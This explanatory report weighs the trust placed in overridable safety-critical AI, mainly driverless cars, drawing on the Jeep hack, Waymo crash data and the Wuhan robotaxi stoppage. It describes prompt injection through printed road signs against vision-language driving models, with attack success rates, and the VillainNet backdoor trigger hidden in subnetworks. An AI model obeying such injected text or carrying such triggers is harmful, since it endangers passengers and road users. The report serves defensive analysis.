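# Whether to Trust Safety-Critical Decisions to AI Systems That Outsiders Could Override

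## What it means to trust a system that others can override

Software drives a driverless taxi, while the fleet company's staff monitor the car remotely and can send it instructions. A passenger has to judge both whether the software drives well and whether it will stay in charge, because a hacker, the company or the police might be able to stop the car or send it somewhere else, and she can't take control from the back seat. People face the same two judgments when they let automated systems set their insulin doses, advise soldiers or score families for a child-protection agency. When is it reasonable to rely on such a system, given that somebody else could override it?

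A decision is safety-critical if getting it wrong or making it too late can kill, injure or do comparable lasting harm. The definition includes lateness because switching a system off can kill people even though the system then makes no wrong decisions, for instance by leaving a car stationary in a motorway lane.

In this report, an override is any act that replaces, steers or stops a system's decision against the expectation of the person who relies on it. In ordinary engineering usage, an override returns control to the user, as when a driver taps the brake to disengage cruise control. Here, an outside party overrides the system, and that term covers everyone except the person relying on it, including intruders, the provider, suppliers and governments. A company that runs driverless taxis is therefore an outside party from its passengers' point of view. An override need not involve wrongdoing.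 If the taxi company discovers a brake defect and halts every car at the kerb, it has overridden the software and probably saved lives.

### Five routes of override

An outside party can get hold of a decision in five ways.

- Intrusion: someone breaks into the system or its network and issues commands from inside, as two researchers did in 2015 with a Jeep on a public road.
- Deceptive input: someone leaves the system intact and feeds it words, images or data that it wrongly treats as instruction or fact. A sticker can make a car misread a stop sign. With language models the name for this is prompt injection, and the bait may be a sentence in an email that the model treats as an order.
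- Tampering before delivery: someone corrupts the training data, plants a hidden trigger in the model or alters the hardware before the customer ever sees the product. A contractor might label training pictures so that a stop sign with a yellow square on it counts as a speed-limit sign, and the car would then drive perfectly until somebody put up a yellow square.
- Provider control: the maker or operator uses its own power to command, update, restrict or switch off the system after delivery. The taxi company does so whenever it orders a car to pull over.
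- Compulsion of the provider by a state: a government makes the company use that power, say by ordering it to lock the doors and drive the passenger to a police station. The litigation over military use of Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, grew out of a government's demands on a provider.

On the first route, Green's *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?* (2026) reports that contestants at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, broke into a Tesla control unit in under 30 seconds in 2024, and that researchers found 49 previously unknown flaws in automotive systems over three days in 2025. The contest time covers only the final run, not the preparation, and breaking into one control unit is much less than steering the car. Still, these results make it hard to believe that a certified vehicle cannot be broken into.

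### Relying on machines and trusting people

*Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, distinguishes trust from reliance, though everyday speech uses the two words almost interchangeably. Baier gives the example of a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have to go on buying there, but with suspicion. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she wrote. Reliance can rest on anything that makes behaviour predictable, including habit, greed and fear of the security guards, whereas trust rests on the other person's good will and leaves the truster exposed if that good will runs out. A failure of reliance is also different from a breach of trust. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed in their clock, but he would not have let them down.

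Later philosophers have doubted that trust is reliance on good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim, and Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor purely for her professionalism. Katherine Hawley therefore argued that to trust people is to believe they have committed to doing something and to rely on them to do it. Commitment fits a taxi company better than good will does, since it is easier to say what a company has promised than how it feels.

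For present purposes the two ideas can stand side by side. Reliance is acting on the expectation that a system will work, whatever one thinks of its motives or its makers. Trust is reliance that also leaves one open to betrayal, because it rests on another's good will or commitment. (Not every breach is a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* recalls that Baier's own phrase was "betrayed, or at least let down". A company that forgets to install a security patch lets its passengers down; one that sells their routes to a stalker betrays them.)

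Strictly speaking, the passenger does not trust the car. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies Baier's test to diagnostic software and concludes that the software cannot be trusted in her sense, because it has no good will towards the patient and no motive to act in the patient's interest. One reply is that trust in a machine is really trust in the people responsible for it, so someone who crosses a bridge trusts its builders and the office that maintains it.

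Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, rejects this reply. When he turns the key of his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire, and no Honda employee performs that act. He holds that one can trust something to do only what one could rely on it to do, so he must be trusting the car. He adds that people hold machines to a standard as well as predicting their behaviour. A car is supposed to start, so its owner gets angry when it doesn't, whereas a bettor has no such grievance when a coin lands the wrong way up. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, gives the example of an old climbing rope. The climber wants to know whether the rope will hold after years of use, and the manufacturer's intentions have little to do with that. For Nguyen, trusting the rope means no longer questioning whether it will hold.

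These objections work well for things their makers no longer control. Nobody at the rope factory can untie the knot. But the taxi company can send a command during the ride, so the passenger relies on what its staff do or don't do at that moment. By Nickel's own principle, this means the staff can be trusted, so the passenger relies on the machine but trusts whoever can still control it.

Baier treats trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B usually has some discretion in looking after C. In her example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the motive, because nobody left the nursery's decoration to the babysitter. Similarly, a provider that halts a taxi with bad brakes stays within what the passenger entrusted to it, but one that diverts the taxi past an advertiser's shop does not.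 The passenger hasn't trusted an intruder with anything, so in that case she relies on the skill of the engineers who were supposed to keep intruders out. Compulsion is harder to fit into this account, since a well-meaning company may still have to obey the order.

### Matching reliance to what the system can do

Once the passenger has settled whom she trusts, she still has to decide how far to rely on the car, and she can rely on it too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, gives examples of both errors. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. The first error is called misuse and the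 second disuse. In a car, disuse can also be fatal. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes the distrustful driver who keeps hold of the wheel when the automation would have driven more safely.

Lee and See use "trust" more loosely than Baier does. They define it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help one reach one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Good trust also has resolution, meaning that a large change in the system's ability produces a correspondingly large change in trust, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to a particular function at a particular time. A passenger with specific trust might happily ride in a car on dry streets at noon but refuse the same car in a snowstorm, or in the week after someone broke into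 the company's servers.

Being generally suspicious does not seem to make people better at judging when to trust a system. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, against 18.7 per cent for the others. This is a single surprising result, but it agrees with studies of trust between people, in which more trusting people were also better at predicting who deserved trust.

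Lee and See divide the information the passenger needs to calibrate her trust into performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (whether people are using it as its designers intended). A long record of safe rides is information about performance. If nobody attacked the cars during those rides, the record can leave her well calibrated about the driving but badly calibrated about override. An intruder uses the car in a way its designers did not intend, and a provider can change the intended purpose overnight with an update. She would need to know who holds that power and what limits it, and few passengers do. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, a survey carried out in late 2023, Inie (2024) noted that most laypeople had too little repeated experience of such systems to form a grounded opinion even of their usefulness.

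### Accidents, attacks and shared faults

Engineers distinguish safety, which is protection against accidents, from security, which is protection against adversaries. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. To guard against noise, Alice also sends a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation, and if noise has changed the message, the numbers will almost certainly differ. The checksum is useless against an adversary, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. Alice then needs a code that also depends on a secret key the adversary does not have.

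The taxi company in the example has the key, so when it orders the car to stop, or a government makes it do so, the command passes every cryptographic check. The checks are working correctly, since they verify only who sent the command, regardless of what the passenger wanted. Ordinary security measures therefore protect mostly against intrusion, deceptive input and tampering. The passenger also needs protection against provider control and state compulsion, which requires limits in hardware, contract or law on what the key-holder can order at all.

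Safety analysis has often defined its scope to exclude adversaries. *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a proposed rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines an outside "event" to include gusts, lightning and bird strikes but exclude sabotage and similar intentional acts. This exclusion made the mathematics easier, as a small invented example shows.

Say a taxi has three braking channels, any one of which can stop it, and each channel fails on one trip in 1,000. If the faults are random and independent, the chance that all three fail on the same trip is

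1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,

or one in a billion. The multiplication is legitimate only because a fault in one channel makes a fault in the next no likelier. Now let one per cent of each channel's failures come from something all three share, such as a bug in common software. That bug strikes on one trip in 100,000 (0.01 × 0.001) and takes out all the channels together. Total brake failure has become about 10,000 times likelier than the first sum suggested. Adding a fourth channel with the same software would barely help, because it would shrink the independent part to one in a trillion and leave the one in 100,000 where it was.

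This is a common-cause failure, in which many units fail together because they share a fault, a supplier or a control channel. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe enough, lists such failures under a separate heading from single failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that they can be a major cause of failure in highly redundant systems, and cites the accident at Three Mile Island's second reactor as one example. Components can meet the first of the NRC's four criteria for logging a common-cause event before they fail, if they have a defect that would have made them fail on demand. A hidden trigger in every car of a fleet is a defect of that kind.

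A deliberate attacker looks for the shared fault. Once he has a working attack on the common software, the chance that the second channel fails after the first is close to 1 instead of one in 1,000, and the joint probability is the probability that somebody attacks and succeeds. Luca Arnaboldi, a cyber security researcher whom Green interviewed, says he cannot calculate the chance that an attacker will put a rock on the road, though once the rock is there it affects the car just as it would in an accident. He concludes that safety and security teams should work together. He is right about the effect on the car, but the calculation still has to treat the two causes differently. One could estimate a rate from past attacks, but the estimate would be out of date as soon as somebody published a new flaw.

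Shared control can also make a whole fleet fail at once. If 1,000 taxis each stall independently on one day in 1,000, the city sees about one stranded taxi a day. If they all depend on one server that fails on one day in 1,000, the daily average and each passenger's risk stay the same, but all 1,000 taxis stall together about once every three years, as when driverless taxis in Wuhan stopped in large numbers. A helpline and towing service sized for one stranded taxi a day would be overwhelmed.

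Much then depends on the fallback, meaning what the system or the person can still do safely once the automated decision is lost or suspect. A car that can pull over without a network connection has a fallback, as does a passenger who can open the door and walk away. A backup that runs through the same server as the main system will fail when that server does.

### The human baseline

All of these risks should be compared with a human baseline, since a passenger who refuses a driverless taxi will probably ride with a human driver, and human drivers crash. The human baseline is the rate of harm when people make the same decisions under the same conditions. The conditions are the most important part of this definition, because the rate means very little without them. The engineers' notion of reliability, as Nickel quotes it, is likewise the probability of working without failure under stated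 conditions for a stated period.

Comparing a driverless car's crash rate with the human average can mislead if the car drives on a different mix of roads. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on motorways and four per million in the city, and drive equally far on each, for an average of 2.5. A driverless taxi that works only in the city and has three injury crashes per million miles looks worse than the average human, but it is safer than human drivers on the same streets. If a driverless car works only on motorways and has two per million, it looks better than average even though its crash rate is twice that of humans on those roads. Differences in weather, time of day and vehicle age can distort the comparison in the same way.

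The comparison also has to count the same kinds of harm for humans and machines. If the human figure comes from police reports and the machine's from its own sensors, the machine will seem worse than it is, because drivers leave many small collisions unreported. The machine's figure should include harm from override, just as the human figure should include harm done by drivers who were drunk, bribed or under threat. The machine's figure is harder to estimate, because a fleet that has run for a few years without a serious attack provides good data on ordinary crashes but almost none on override. A single fleet-wide event could cause more harm than all the crashes recorded until then.

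## Cars taken over from outside

In the summer of 2015, Wired reporter Andy Greenberg drove a Jeep Cherokee onto a highway so that two hackers could attack it. The hackers, Twitter security engineer Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive, were miles away, in Fortune's (2015) retelling. They cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

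Valasek and Miller sent commands through the car's entertainment system that could affect the steering, throttle and ignition. Greenberg reported, however, that they could turn the wheel only in reverse gear, and in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) they claimed physical control of only "some aspects of the vehicle".

### How a radio reached the brakes

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that exchange messages over an internal network, usually a CAN bus. A traditional CAN bus cannot verify who sent a message, so the brake computer acts on any message with the right format, whichever part of the car it came from. This was reasonable when every part on the network was sealed inside the car.

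The Jeep's radio was connected to both that internal network and Sprint's mobile phone network. According to the chronology that the manufacturer, FCA US (2015), gave its regulator, a communications port on the radio had been left open by mistake and accepted commands from unauthenticated sources, and the radio's firewall let outside devices through by default. An intruder on Sprint's network could therefore reach the radio and work from there to the brakes.

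The connection was a design choice. Harman, which built the radio, also supplied other car makers, but CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio* reports that the regulator found that their radios were different. Audi and Bentley had divided their cars' communications into separate domains, with several layers of security between them.

Researchers had been injecting messages into car networks since 2010. CERT/CC, a US centre that catalogues software flaws, cites a 2011 paper in which experimenters gained remote control of a car's physical functions. That result weakened an objection Valasek and Miller recall hearing from critics, that an attacker would need to get close to the car. This time the hackers named the model and put a reporter in the driver's seat.

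### The recall

FCA had known about the flaw since January 2014, when a hired tester found it. The company built the first fixes into new cars from July that year, but owners of older cars got nothing until July 2015. On 21 July, the day Greenberg's article came out, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked FCA for a formal safety recall. Two days later, the company recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. An FCA committee decided that the flaw did not meet the legal definition of a "defect" and described the recall as a precaution.

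Two repairs followed, at very different speeds. Sprint blocked the open port across its network by 23 July, which closed the known long-range route into all the cars at once, without any action by owners. The software update had to be installed car by car, from a USB drive sent by post or at a dealer's. By October 2015 owners and dealers had updated 537,305 of 1,416,376 vehicles, or 38 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016). According to the 2017 edition, the figure had reached 98.6 per cent by July 2017, two years after the recall. The remote connection that let the intruders in was also the fastest way to keep them out, so removing the provider's remote power over a fleet would make the cars less safe in one respect, by slowing urgent repairs.

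### What contest hackers break into

Entertainment units are still a favourite target. Contestants at Pwn2Own Automotive in January 2026 earned $1,047,000 for 76 previously unknown flaws, according to Childs (2026) in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*. The previous year's total was 49 flaws. The count depends on how many teams enter and what the organisers offer prizes for, so the rise does not mean that car security worsened by the same proportion.

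Which systems the teams broke into matters more than the total. Childs's first-day results list mostly chargers and entertainment units sold as accessories. One team took over a Tesla's entertainment system, but its USB attack requires someone at the car. On the third day, another team got the video game Doom running on a charger. Neither day's list includes control of a moving car. But the Jeep's attackers also started from a radio, so how serious such a break-in is depends on which other systems in the car the radio can reach.

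### Signs that give orders

Miller and Valasek had to get inside the car's network, but an attacker using deceptive input can simply put a sign beside the road. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied this attack on vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in text. Some researchers want such models in vehicles because they can reason about unusual situations that no training set covers. But because these models can read road signs, they can also read one that somebody has put up to mislead them.

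One of their targets was DriveLM, a research system in which a model answers a series of questions about six camera images from around the car, ending with a driving action such as "brake". The attackers knew the model's task and standing instructions and could query it, but could not see inside it. They first searched for the words most likely to change its answer, then for the colours and placement that made those words most effective. They optimised each sign over a set of images so that it would also work on views they had not seen. Wording mattered more than appearance, but appearance could also change the model's decision. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, DriveLM correctly stopped despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours.

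They then used a small robotic vehicle in a hallway, with a second one parked in front of it as an obstacle, and taped printed signs on or beside the obstacle. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL, both from 2024. The figures are the share of cases in which the model issued the command the attacker wanted.

| Test | Model | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
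| DriveLM, new images | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Small vehicle, sign to one side | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The "no sign" column shows that on new images InternVL produced the attacker's command a third of the time without an attack, so the sign added about 18 points, and the results varied widely. GPT-4o drove better than InternVL when there was no sign, but was easier to mislead with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better reading of text. In one hallway test, its explanation mentioned that the vehicle could collide if it moved forward, but then described a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" as "suggesting it is safe to move forward".

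The attacks were scored on photographs, and a success meant that the system gave a wrong command, not that a vehicle crashed. The team also ran a test in a flight simulator, where the system's commands controlled a drone choosing between a clear roof and one strewn with debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but chose the other roof in 92 per cent of runs when it had a sign reading "Safe to land".

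Applying these results to cars on the road takes some care, because DriveLM used only cameras. Ismail (2026) reports in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that, according to a source at a self-driving firm, no production car yet let a vision-language model control its behaviour by itself. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, told him the attack would matter only for a car that relied on one such model alone for sensing and control. In Mobileye's example, a car decides whether to brake by a majority vote among camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and a printed word can fool only the camera.

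That is a good defence against driving into a pedestrian, whom radar and lidar can detect, but a weaker one against turning the wrong way into an empty one-way street, because neither sensor can read the real sign or the fake one. Mobileye addresses this with a map built from many cars' journeys, which lets the system give less weight to a new sign that other drivers have ignored.

Some working systems already include language-trained models. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model, trained using Google's Gemini, that reasons about rare scenes. The model runs alongside a faster component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the slower model can prompt the car to turn round even though the lane is clear. Waymo (2026) assigns real-time control to the fast component. A misleading sign might therefore be more likely to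 send such a car on a detour than into a crowd, though CHAI did not test such a system.

Monika reported in *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* that the Chinese car maker XPeng said it would start sending customers a new driving model in March 2026, a few weeks after Ismail's article. According to Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng Announces*, the model skips the language step and turns what the cameras see directly into driving commands. CHAI corrupts the written command between seeing and acting, and this model has no such command. But a single model running from camera to control is also close to the design that Mobileye said would be a concern.

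### A trigger hidden in training

Someone who helps build the model can tamper with it before delivery, without needing a sign or a network connection on the day of the attack. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) explains that crude poisoning of the training data is usually noticed because the model performs badly, so the model is unlikely to reach production. A hidden trigger, like the yellow square on the stop sign, is harder to spot.

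In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) made such a trigger even harder to find. They used a SuperNet, a neural network containing up to 10<sup>19</sup> smaller networks that share the same internal numbers. A car could switch among these subnetworks as conditions change, using a slow, accurate one in a storm and a faster one in sunshine. When the team planted a trigger in the ordinary way, it spread through the shared numbers to virtually every subnetwork, so a tester who checked almost any of them would find it. VillainNet adds a training penalty that grows with a subnetwork's distance from the one the attacker targets, which keeps the trigger mostly in the target and similar subnetworks. If the target is a subnetwork used only in storms, the car might pass every test in good weather without revealing the trigger.

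The attack's headline success rate is about 99 per cent. But on German traffic signs, the test closest to driving, the trigger worked on the targeted subnetworks in 88.6 per cent of cases with one type of network and 96.4 per cent with another, while the rate for other subnetworks stayed near chance. A defender had to test 66 subnetworks on average to find the trigger, and 250 in the hardest case.

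Georgia Tech's press release, *Researchers Warn AI 'Blind Spot' Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, goes much further than the experiments, claiming that the attack gives hackers control of the vehicle and could let them hold passengers hostage. No vehicle was involved in the tests, which showed that software would misclassify a doctored picture of a road sign. That could be dangerous in a car but falls far short of controlling one. The release also calls the extra testing infeasible, but running 66 tests instead of one looks manageable for a car maker, given that the whole academic evaluation took about 100 hours on modest equipment. The harder problem is that the defender must first suspect a trigger. For their part, attackers need both detailed knowledge of how the car picks its subnetwork and access to the training process through a supplier, an insider or malware.

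### A failure rate for parts, a judgement for attackers

Car makers manage accidents and attacks under different standards. ISO 26262, the older of the two main ones, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Engineers take a hazard, such as the brakes slamming on unprompted at motorway speed, and rate it on three scales: how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily the driver could keep control. Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, or no level if ordinary quality control is enough. Only the worst rating on all three scales yields D, and a rating one step lower on any one scale yields C. Nobody in a driverless taxi can take control, so the third rating will usually be the worst possible.

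The level determines how strictly the company must design, review and test the part. It also brings a number. For level D the target is fewer than 10<sup>−8</sup> dangerous failures per hour from random hardware faults, or one in 100 million hours; for B and C it is ten times looser. Suppose a brake sensor fails once in 10 million hours and the car's self-checks catch 95 per cent of those failures in time. The dangerous remainder is

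0.05 × 10<sup>−7</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour,

which uses up half the allowance. A fleet the size of the Jeep recall, with each car driven 300 hours a year, covers 420 million hours, so even a system exactly at the limit would fail dangerously about four times a year somewhere in the fleet.

Engineers can make this calculation because chips and sensors wear out regardless of anyone's intentions, and because they can run thousands of them and count the failures. ISO 26262 sets no such failure rate for software. A bug is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, so the standard prescribes careful development methods instead.

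ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers attacks on vehicles. Engineers list what an attacker might want to corrupt, such as the messages to the brakes, and trace the ways an attacker could reach it. They rate the harm, rate the feasibility of the attack from "very low" to "high", and combine the two ratings into a risk value. The company then decides whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk.

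The standard allows engineers to judge feasibility by more than one method, and the choice can greatly change the result. One method adds up the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack requires. Miller and Valasek were experts who had spent a year on their research, so this method would put the Jeep attack near the bottom of the scale. Another method depends only on where the attacker has to be and rates an attack over a network as highly feasible, so it would put the Jeep attack at the top. Both ratings are defensible, but they are not probabilities. A rating of "low" doesn't give a rate per hour, so nobody can add it to 10<sup>−8</sup> to get the total risk of brake failure. Feasibility also changes once an expert has published a working attack, because the next attacker no longer needs a year of research.

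Two UN regulations give this work legal force. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system, which an authority audits and certifies for up to three years at a time, and to keep watching for attacks after they have sold the cars. Green notes that the rules have applied to new vehicles in dozens of markets since July 2024. The United States, where FCA recalled its Jeeps, does not belong to the underlying agreement. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates from tampering, track which versions are in which cars, and make sure that a failed installation leaves the car safe. These rules make it harder for an outsider to pass off his own software as an update, but they do much less for an owner who objects to a genuine update from the manufacturer.

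Learned driving software fits both standards poorly. Arnaboldi, the researcher whom Green interviewed, says that without a written specification he cannot check whether an output is correct. In the CHAI experiments, no part failed and nobody broke into the system. The camera worked, and the model read the words accurately.

### When a safety case leaves out attackers

Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, who work on assurance for critical systems, summarize the link between safety and security as "if it is not secure, it is not safe". Their argument concerns the safety case, a structured document in which a company claims that a system is safe and gives its reasoning and evidence. The case for a set of brakes might cite the hardware failure rate and assume that the brake computer receives messages only from the car's own parts. If an intruder can send messages too, that assumption is false and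 the conclusion no longer follows, even though every test result is still correct. Miller and Valasek would have disabled the Jeep's brakes even if the brakes had met the 10<sup>−8</sup> target.

Taken literally, the slogan would mean that no car is safe, since no connected car is perfectly secure and anyone with cutters can sever a brake line on an old one. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for separating safety and security in Chinese, which uses one word for both, gives a more careful reading in which a security problem can defeat a safety argument but is not the same thing as a safety problem. It cites guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority that treats a safety case as incomplete if it ignores the effects of security. On this reading, a manufacturer may accept some risk of attack if it states the risk and justifies accepting it. FCA's committee instead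 decided that a way for attackers to reach the brakes was not a safety defect.

Most safety engineers seem to accept in principle that safety depends on security. Most of the 95 who answered this part of a survey for *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) agreed with this, and that a lack of collaboration between safety and security engineers does harm. They also agreed that the two groups rarely work together when setting requirements or checking the finished system.

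### Malicious takeovers on the road

Greenberg had agreed to the attack on his Jeep. It is harder to establish whether anyone has done the same to an unwilling driver. The firmest official answer is in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the agency's inquiry into the recalled cars. Investigators reviewed 30 reports from owners who suspected hackers of stealing from their cars or making them malfunction. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning, but three described engine stalls and one described sudden acceleration. The agency confirmed no hacking, and no report matched the steering and braking effects that the researchers had produced.

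The inquiry covered one company's vehicles up to January 2016, so it cannot show that no malicious takeover of a moving car has ever happened. Green reports that cyberattacks on automotive and mobility organisations more than doubled in 2025, and that 92 per cent of them were remote. But those attacks may have been aimed at customer records or factories, so the figures do not show that anyone took control of a car. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* found no known incident of poisoned training data as of March 2024.

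Many of the Jeeps had been on the road with the open port for up to three years, and neither FCA nor NHTSA found anyone who had exploited it maliciously. This seems to be because few people had both the skill to get in and a reason to hurt a stranger in a Jeep, since the engineering was not what kept attackers out. Someone with the skill could gain a reason much faster than a car maker could update a million radios.

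An attack also might not have shown up in the records. Twenty-six of the 30 reports arrived after Greenberg's article, which suggests that owners think of hacking mainly when it is in the news. If a car had surged forward in 2014, the driver would probably have blamed the throttle, or the police would have put it down to driver error.

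## Driverless taxis and failures of a whole fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, must report its crashes to NHTSA. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its crash record is probably the strongest evidence that a machine can do better than humans at a safety-critical task. Waymo's figures cover five US metropolitan areas and include crashes that other drivers caused.

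| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Fewer crashes than expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |

The figure for serious crashes is based on very few events. The percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance and that Waymo's cars had three, apparently one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. A count that small depends a good deal on luck, and the long-run average could plausibly be as high as nine. Even nine crashes would be roughly 85 per cent fewer than 58.

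An earlier set of figures from Waymo (2026), covering 220 million miles to the end of March, also implies three serious crashes, so the company counted no new ones in the next 50 million miles. That number could rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers base their benchmark for human drivers on police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the taxis operate. They count only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways and weight each area by how much Waymo drives there. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix.

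NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises its benchmark for human drivers' injury crashes to include them. If the adjustment only scales up the police count, removing it would lower the benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes. The benchmarks for serious-injury and airbag-deployment crashes are not adjusted for underreporting, and this omission favours the human drivers, if anything.

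The researchers also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A taxi that hits another car after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, yet it would look twice as bad against a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles.

In 2025 Kusano and colleagues used this approach in a peer-reviewed study that compared crash rates by crash type over 56.7 million Waymo miles. The same breakdown over the longer distance shows the largest reduction at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, perhaps because careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind.

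### Objections to the comparison

Waymo did the analysis itself, and critics want more independent evaluations, according to Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times. The company replies that its crash counts come from reports it must file with the regulator, and that anyone can download the data and redo the calculation. In a comment Waymo published, Carol Flannagan of UMTRI, a research institute, said the consistency across cities supported the conclusions.

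The reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers and found that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer cars alone do not explain Waymo's advantage. But Swiss Re worked with Waymo on this research, so it is not fully independent.

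Quartz also reports the objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. This limits the scope of the comparison but does not undermine the result on those roads. Waymo's figures provide little evidence about motorways and none about heavy snow, which none of the five areas gets. The company also cannot adjust for time of day, because the official mileage data are annual averages. Human drivers crash more late at night, so the comparison understates Waymo's advantage if its taxis drive unusually often at that time, and overstates it if they drive mostly by day.

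The mileage is also too small to settle whether the cars prevent deaths, and Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes. If human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an illustrative rate, they would average 2.7 over 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than they are would still have about a 7 per cent chance of having none, so even a perfect record would fall just short of the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Waymo points to simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Those results are encouraging, but they depend on Waymo's model of how the other road users would have reacted.

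The benchmark includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones, so a sober, attentive driver may well be safer than it. Waymo says it cannot build a comparable benchmark for unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. For a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, the average of all its drivers is still the more useful comparison.

A harder problem is that Waymo pools the miles driven by all its past software versions. An update can quickly change how every car in the fleet drives, whereas no single event does that to every human driver in Phoenix. Waymo reviews each version before release, but the crash record cannot show how the next one will perform.

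Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no contact with the taxi. Waymo counts a collision with one of its cars stopped in the road, but not a collision between two other vehicles swerving to avoid the stopped car, or the delay to a fire engine stuck behind it. Baidu (2026), the Chinese internet company that runs the Apollo Go taxi service, claims about one airbag deployment per 14.4 million kilometres for its fleet up to the end of June, a period that includes the evening when more than 100 of its cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan.

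### The Wuhan stoppage

At 8.57 pm on 31 March 2026, Wuhan police began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars stuck in the road, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of stuck cars at 100 or more, Reuters reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some had stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads.

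One passenger, a Mr Lu, was stranded on an elevated road with lorries speeding past on both sides. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Hong Kong news report, says the emergency button did not connect him to anyone and calls from the rear screen kept cutting off. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the side of the road, but he still did not dare get out. He left after 11 pm, when police and an Apollo Go driver reached him. A passing traffic officer helped another passenger, a Ms Zhou, leave the elevated road where she was stranded, but the company still charged her the fare.

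Other passengers got out easily. One told reporters that the screen showed a message that help would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, he pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached an agent, who said he could leave. He then opened the door and walked away, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on the service's later return.

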